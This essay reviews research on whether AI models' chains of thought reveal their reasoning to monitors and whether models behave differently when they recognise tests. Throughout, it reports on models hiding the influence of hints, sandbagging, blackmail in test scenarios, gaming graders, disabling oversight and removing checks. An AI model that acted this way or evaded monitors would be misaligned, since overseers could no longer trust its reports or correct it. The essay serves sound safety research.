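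For simple hints, the excess ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was highest for GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation, it fell close to zero for most models, but was still 5 points for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Qwen3.5-122B, which had a different type of hard hint. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed the hard hints but nearly always acknowledged them. These results agree with the rescue, but writing out a hard hint might instead have made a model less likely to follow it, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

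Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much each model needed written reasoning, by subtracting its accuracy without it from its accuracy with it. They used five kinds of puzzle at three levels of difficulty. On multiplication of long numbers, writing added at most 0.12 to the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, but between 0.44 and 0.56 to that of GPT-5.5. So whether a task is hard depends on the model.

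Dhoot and colleagues also found that the need to write did not predict how often a model mentioned a hint, which is awkward for the rescue's explanation. But it is good news for monitors that no model silently followed any kind of puzzle hint more than 30 per cent of the time, even where it could have solved the puzzle without writing. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has given models a habit of writing things out. Such a habit would give weaker protection than a need to write, because further training could remove it.

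Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a more serious gap. A model may need written reasoning for a task but not for the influence that a monitor is looking for. For example, a model diagnosing a patient from laboratory results may need to write out the unit conversions, then let the patient's sex sway the diagnosis without mentioning it.

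They looked for this in several difficult tasks with models from the Qwen and Gemma families. To make sure that writing was necessary, they counted only cases in which the model gave the right answer less than 1 per cent of the time without it. They then compared p₁, the chance of the right answer when the prompt included a certain fact, with p₀, the chance when it did not. The share of right answers that depended on the fact is at least

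(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If a model is right 50 per cent of the time when given a fact and 40 per cent of the time without it, the fact must have made a difference in at least a fifth of the right answers it gave with the fact. Faithful chains of thought should mention the fact's influence at least that often. In a medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the right answers and another clinical fact at least 24 per cent, but the models' chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

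A patient's sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis, so this was not deception. But a monitor would also miss a bad reason that worked in the same way. METR had partly anticipated the problem, warning that the text may not reveal simple behaviour such as considering a protected characteristic when judging a CV. The experiment therefore counts against the version of the rescue that requires only a hard task, but not against the version that requires the suspicious reasoning itself to be hard.

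Bürger and colleagues suggest a more exact version. They expect monitors to work when a model has to devote some number m of consecutive forward passes mainly to the suspicious part. This covers fewer cases than the original claim but is easier to test. However, m is still a free parameter, so a defender who never specifies it could explain any failure by saying that m was too small.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

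By late 2025 researchers were also measuring *monitorability*, how well a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's actions. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers proposed testing whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, a check they regard as a lower bound and an early warning.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by Melody Guan and colleagues, takes a broader approach, with three kinds of test. A monitor must detect whether a hint or other change influenced the answer, which steps the model took, or whether the result has some property, such as cheating on a coding task. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. Flagging everything scores 0 and tossing a coin scores 0.25, while METR's monitor would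 have scored about 0.96. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that monitors did much better with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra across most lengths of reasoning. Most of the drop arose because Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared chains of the same length, and mostly closed for longer chains.

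In a few tests the gap remained even then. In one, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its chain of thought gave a reason that looked independent of the opinion. Bürger and colleagues had found much the same in their medical task. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code tidying, where GPT-5.6 Sol had more openly described it as a way round the rules.

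Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than before, partly because its final answers acknowledged hints more often, but those that also saw its reasoning generally did worse. The framework in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for this kind of oversight. One is that the reasoning must add something to what the actions already show, and Astra's reasoning added less.

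In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes avoid its monitors, though the company's *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that this risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. METR and Google DeepMind had already used the same argument to explain the hint experiments.

However, models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how hard a maths problem each model could solve in a single forward pass. It measured difficulty by how long a problem takes a person, and estimated the length at which each model succeeds half the time. That length was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, more than eight times as long. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data.

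The rescue explains Astra's results quite well. If a model can do more without writing, q rises for many tasks and disclosure should fall. But the rescue protects fewer tasks with each such improvement. It would also become circular if its defenders took every omission as proof that the task was easy for the model. METR avoided this by measuring q before it looked at the chains of thought, and later tests need to do the same.

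### Will future models still need to write?

The narrow form of the rescue is that today's models have to show their reasoning when the suspicious part is hard for them. METR's results and the replication by Dhoot and colleagues support it. The broad form extends this claim to future models. METR did not claim that, and said that models might eventually stop benefiting from written reasoning, or that developers might design and train them differently.

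The best argument for the broad form comes from the design of the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A Transformer with 100 layers can do only about 100 steps in a row before it has to write a token. By writing 1,000 tokens it can do about 100,000, but any sequence much longer than 100 steps has to pass through the text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, call the longest computation a model can do without passing through readable text its *opaque serial depth*.

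Developers could remove this limit by letting a model pass its internal numbers directly from one token to the next. The 100,000 steps could then happen without any text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) already named such designs as a threat.

Nathan Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked out rules for which tokens count as readable and found that depth had grown only slowly in openly available models. A developer can calculate their measure before training begins. By design, however, it does not account for ordinary training, so it would not detect a model that had learned to write reasoning nobody could follow.

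Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist answered that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

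If he is right, the depth argument supports the broad form less than it seems to. Depth has at most doubled in the more than three years since GPT-4 came out in 2023, while the difficulty of the maths that OpenAI's models can do silently rose more than eightfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra alone. Depth limits how many steps a model can take without writing, but not how much it can do in those steps. A future model could therefore stop needing written reasoning for many dangerous tasks even if nobody changed the design.

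The broad form also depends on how hard the dangerous tasks will be. Dhoot and colleagues think the worst abilities may lie at the edge of what a model can do, where it still has to write out its reasoning. That is possible for a long research project, but much less likely for a biased judgement or a deliberately wrong answer to a short question. Nobody has shown that dangerous tasks get harder as fast as models improve at reasoning without writing, and each new model could change whether those tasks require it to write.

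OpenAI writes that it will not accept further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. A published number for that limit would give outsiders something to check. *Astra is hard to monitor*, another LessWrong post, predicts that within a year the chain of thought will very probably be unable to do the job it does now. That forecast is easy to test, because OpenAI can run the same tests on its next models.

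## Is "the model knew it was being tested" a testable explanation?

Some alignment researchers expect capable AI models to develop aims that their developers did not intend, and to hide them. They call this *scheming*. Yet many safety tests find little bad behaviour. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a safety report from September 2025, describes tests in which models in invented situations could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, or frame a user for a crime to gain money or power. Earlier Claude models consistently crossed ethical lines in these tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 prompts.

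When models show less bad behaviour in tests than expected, people who worry about scheming can reply that the model recognised the test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This reply keeps the core claim that capable models are prone to bad aims, but gives up the auxiliary hypothesis that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Like the Neptune hypothesis, it explains an anomaly by an unseen cause.

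To look for this cause, researchers can check whether the model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested, look for an internal signal that distinguishes tests from real use, or suppress that signal and see whether the behaviour changes. A written remark or an internal signal shows only that the model is aware of the test. *A framework for eval awareness*, a LessWrong post, treats a model's awareness and any change in its behaviour as separate questions. Even a change in behaviour would not show that the model has a hidden aim, since it may just be doing what it thinks the tester wants.

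### Models do recognise tests

In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.95 on transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task. But all the models labeled too many transcripts as tests, so a model's remark that it is being tested is weaker evidence than it sounds.

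Such remarks have become more common. The UK's AI Security Institute found that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 commented on being in a test in 16.6 per cent of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found clear references to being tested in 58 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 22 per cent for Opus 4.1. The rate depends heavily on the test, since the two figures for Opus 4.1 differ more than tenfold. When the institute asked Sonnet 4.5 directly whether a situation was a test, it did no better than earlier models. It may have been commenting on tests more often without being better at distinguishing them from real use.

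Part of this increase comes from training. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes remarked that it was in an alignment test, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. In a follow-up that OpenAI published in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya traced these remarks to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful answers. The share of alignment tests in which the model made such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during this stage, although OpenAI was not training it on alignment tasks.

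The remarks also depend on the consequences of the score. In one test, the model reads in its prompt that it is being evaluated and that a high score will prevent its release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared this with a version in which a low score prevents release. Both prompts gave the model the same information about being in a test, but it mentioned being tested more often as training went on only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly on purpose.

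Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a signal inside six openly available models. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in the model's activations to get a direction. In every model, this direction separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, though at some layers it did worse than guessing. Picking the best layer overstates the result a little, but random directions did not separate the two kinds of text in the same way.

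The signal barely predicted which questions would make a model mention a test. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no such remark, and the correlation between signal and remarks stayed below 0.19, about the same as for random directions. Yet when Heidari and colleagues pushed three of the models, Qwen3-8B and two Olmo models, towards the test side of the direction, remarks became more common. So the signal can influence what a model writes, but neither measure can replace the other, and a researcher who may choose between them after seeing the results has a free parameter.

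The existence of evaluation awareness is now hardly in dispute, and models in 2026 have shown more of it, some of it harder to see. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model showed awareness that left no trace in its written reasoning. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

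### How much would awareness have to explain?

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Let a be the share of runs in which it recognises the test, b the rate of bad behaviour in the other runs, and r the rate that testers observe. Then

r = (1 − a) × b

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail and sabotage tests, r is 2 in 52,000, which gives the share of runs the model must have recognised as tests if awareness is the whole explanation.

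| Bad behaviour when the model does not recognise the test (b) | Share of runs it must have recognised (a) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 96% |

If the model sometimes misbehaves even when it recognises the test, the share of runs it recognises must be higher still. So the 58 per cent awareness rate from Apollo's separate tests is too low to explain a score this good. A defender has to claim that the model recognised nearly every run, often without mentioning it.

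Anthropic made almost that claim about a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the company declined to publish full results from the same kind of test. It explained that the prompts were variants of three scenarios, and that Haiku had openly recognised all three in many runs, so it had probably recognised them silently in others. This is plausible, and it means the 52,000 prompts amounted to something closer to three tests. An obvious check is to write new scenarios the model has not seen.

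### What happens when researchers change the awareness

Anthropic also intervened directly on Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, internal features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. They were active when the model read the emails that set up the blackmail scenario. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that the researchers found the features with sparse autoencoders and also used directions taken from pairs of phrases, one presenting a scenario as fiction and the other as real.

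This is better evidence than any number of written remarks because it connects the awareness to the behaviour. But a feature for AI safety may help a model recognise that blackmail is wrong, as well as helping it recognise a test. If so, suppressing the feature would cause bad behaviour even in a model that did not know whether it was being tested. Strong interference can also damage a model. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some settings. The result is therefore most convincing when suppressing unrelated features equally strongly has less effect.

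A second check is to try the method on a model known to behave differently in tests. Hua and his colleagues have trained such models on purpose. A researcher can suppress awareness of being tested in one of them and see whether the hidden behaviour appears, much as Raymond Davis added a known amount of argon to his tank to make sure he could recover it. If the behaviour appears, the good behaviour of another model that persists after the same treatment probably didn't depend on awareness.

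Apollo's results point in the same direction as Anthropic's. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), by Apollo's head, says that covert misbehaviour increased when awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. Apollo also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes more honest when its reasoning showed that it had recognised a test. Apollo concluded that it could not rule out awareness as a partial cause of the model's low deception rate, which is much weaker than claiming that awareness explains it.

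A simpler experiment is to tell the model it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added one line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it. Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The author spent a couple of days on the experiment, used one unusual task, and calls the results tentative.

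If these results hold up, they count against both extreme positions. Fable 5.2 clearly behaves better when told that its behaviour is being measured, so a low misbehaviour score on an obvious test may make it look better than it is. But if it had already recognised the task as a test in nearly every run, the line telling it so would have made little difference.

Other evidence suggests that awareness was not the main reason for Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, points out that the model also did better in situations that looked just like real use, where it could not have known it was being tested. Anthropic's staff had used early versions for ordinary programming, and when an older model checked about a tenth of those versions' actions, it found no more concerning behaviour than before, though ordinary programming offers few chances for blackmail.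 In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use and that the model mentioned tests much more often, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Models can also look worse in tests

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how often six OpenAI models respected warnings they came across during long tasks, in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of real programming work. All six respected the warnings less often in the test. If awareness of being tested simply made models behave well, they would have done better there.

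Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection (text that an attacker plants to divert a model from its task). That makes sense, because a model that takes the warning for an attacker's trick will ignore it.

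Those figures alone can't show that the guess caused the difference, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what the models were told. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the right purpose raised its success rate, and telling it the wrong one lowered it. The test matched the real cases only roughly, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

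This result improves the original explanation. A defender could use "the model knew it was being tested" to explain either a higher or a lower score. "The model did what it thought the test rewarded" predicts the direction once researchers know what the model thought the test rewarded. It may also explain why one added line mattered so much for Fable 5.2, since that line mentioned both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured.

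Two other studies fit the revised explanation. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined a Qwen model's answers to risky requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but Anthropic could get it to agree by telling it that someone would grade its answer.

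Schoen and Nitishinskaya's results for o3 also make the simple version hard to defend. They use the word *metagaming* for any reasoning about how a task is graded or watched. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent between the end of the reinforcement learning they studied and the model's release, and bad behaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. In a test about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and bad behaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. If thinking about the test kept the model honest, the two rates should have moved in opposite directions. The model may instead have learned to behave well in the second test, or learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still trying to tell these two explanations apart.

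### What tests and real use have caught

Tests can still catch capable models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes auditor agents, AI systems that keep changing a task until a model misbehaves. These agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a restricted environment and inventing records to replace lost ones. Ordinary tests also kept some value. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, all the models did worse in the test than in real use, but those that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

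UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports independent tests by the startup Gray Swan, which measured how often models exploit flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's score is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable models now recognise every test and behave well during it. Astra's score is harder to interpret, because a model would score well whether it had stopped cheating or cheated only when it detected no test. OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

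OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that staff using a model built for long tasks had seen new kinds of failure that tests before its internal release had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access. This supports the general complaint that good scores can mislead, but the model need not have known it was being tested. The older tests did not cover what happens when a model works for a long time, so a model could have passed them without noticing they were tests.

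None of these failures is clearly scheming either. A model that removes a check to finish a programming task has done something its user would not want, but it may have had no aim beyond finishing. The tests show that models sometimes behave badly and that testers can find this behaviour. Critics of scheming research have most to say about whether a hidden aim lies behind it.

### Washoe, Koko and Nim Chimpsky

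*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares scheming research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. The gorilla Koko's trainer credited her with more than 1,000 signs. By 1978 many researchers thought they were close to talking with animals.

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for the same when he began work with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. But he recorded every session and counted the signs, and on the recordings he saw that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous sentence was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange. Nim might have learned only that making lots of signs brought food or tickling. After Terrace published, funding for the field collapsed.

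Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the AI Security Institute, argue that ape-language research went wrong because researchers were excited about their hypothesis, did not guard against their own hopes, relied on anecdotes without control conditions, and had no clear theory. Nobody had asked what a more ordinary explanation would predict. Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in research on scheming, which often presents a few striking passages from a model's reasoning as evidence of intent.

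They also break the claim of scheming into parts that researchers can test separately: whether a model has aims that differ from what people want, pursues them without instructions, hides what it is doing, and knows that it is an AI system that people can retrain. In one well-known experiment, researchers told models to pursue a goal at all costs, then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some disabled an oversight mechanism. A more ordinary explanation than scheming is that they were following the prompt.

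Terrace complained that the apes were reacting to cues from the people who tested them. People who think that models behave well because they recognise tests are making the same complaint. A sceptic can just as easily say that a model committed blackmail in an invented company because it recognised a story in which somebody was supposed to commit blackmail. Anyone who allows this explanation for results they dislike has to allow it for results they like.

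Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk seriously. Reinforcement learning often produces behaviour that nobody intended, the texts that models learn from are full of people scheming, and models already set themselves intermediate goals.

Researchers have adopted some of their advice. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months later, it varied details of its scenarios to see which ones mattered, and cited their paper as a guide to making the tests more realistic and rigorous. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's reversed test, in which a low score instead of a high one prevents release, is the kind of control the ape researchers lacked. The prompt gives the model no goal, so "it was following instructions" does not easily explain why the released o3 misbehaved in 10.8 per cent of runs of the original version. But the two researchers admit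 that they cannot tell why from the model's reasoning.

### Can anything count against the fear?

The bluntest criticism of the scheming hypothesis is that nothing could refute it. If a model misbehaves in a test, a defender can count that as confirmation, and if it behaves well, the defender can say it was hiding its intentions. A defender who reasons this way makes the same mistake as Priestley, whose last account of water fitted almost any result.

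*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons why a model may react to cues found only in tests. Its good behaviour may be fragile and fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations, or the model may be choosing its behaviour strategically. The two look identical within the test, so even careful researchers cannot tell them apart by running more tests of the same kind.

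But the awareness explanation cannot make a good result count as evidence of bad aims. Suppose one thinks beforehand that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model hides bad aims. A model that hides them would pass the test 20 per cent of the time if it did not recognise it, and always if it did, while a model without bad aims always passes. After a pass, the chance of hidden aims is

- about 2 per cent if the model never recognises the test,
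- about 6 per cent if it recognises it half the time,
- 10 per cent if it always does.

If a model always recognises the test, a pass is no evidence about its aims, and the probability that they are bad stays at 10 per cent. (It could rise slightly if well-meaning models sometimes fail, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study.) So somebody who discounts every good result because of awareness still needs a separate reason to believe the aims are bad.

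People who explain a result by saying the model knew it was being tested should say how often it must have recognised the test, and in which direction that should have moved the score. They should accept three results as evidence against this explanation. The first is that the model keeps behaving well after researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, using a method that exposed models trained to act differently in tests. The second is that the model behaves well on tasks it cannot tell from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a way to build such tasks, by having a new model continue real conversations from an earlier one. OpenAI warns that simulated tool responses can still reveal the test, so researchers should check how well the model can tell the difference. The third is that real use, over enough time and in risky enough settings,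 turns up no more failures than the tests predicted.

People who take good scores at face value should, for their part, give up that reading if suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increases bad behaviour and suppressing unrelated features equally strongly does not, or if one line about a benchmark cuts cheating by a factor of five, as it may have done for Fable 5.2. They should also accept that a test is no use for a model that recognises it every time. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge one leading model because the model so often mentioned being in a test, which was a better response than publishing a score.

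Evidence of scheming has to show more than a change in behaviour. A model with a hidden aim should make similar choices in different situations, without a prompt that supplies the aim, even when its view of what the grader wants changes. Qi's trained model suggests that a model's bad behaviour can instead follow its guess about the grader. If it always does, the model has a serious defect, but the pattern counts against a hidden aim. If the behaviour keeps serving the same end whatever the model thinks the grader wants, a sceptic who still calls it play-acting is dismissing contrary evidence, as defenders of hidden scheming do when they discount every good score.

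Some people now expect models to suspect a test all the time, including thezvi, who thinks it is safe to assume this of future Astra models unless OpenAI changes course. That would make tests harder to interpret, but it would also weaken the original rescue, because a model that treats everything as a test has no occasion to behave differently in real use. Hiding a bad aim helps a model only if it can tell when nobody is checking, and researchers can measure that ability.
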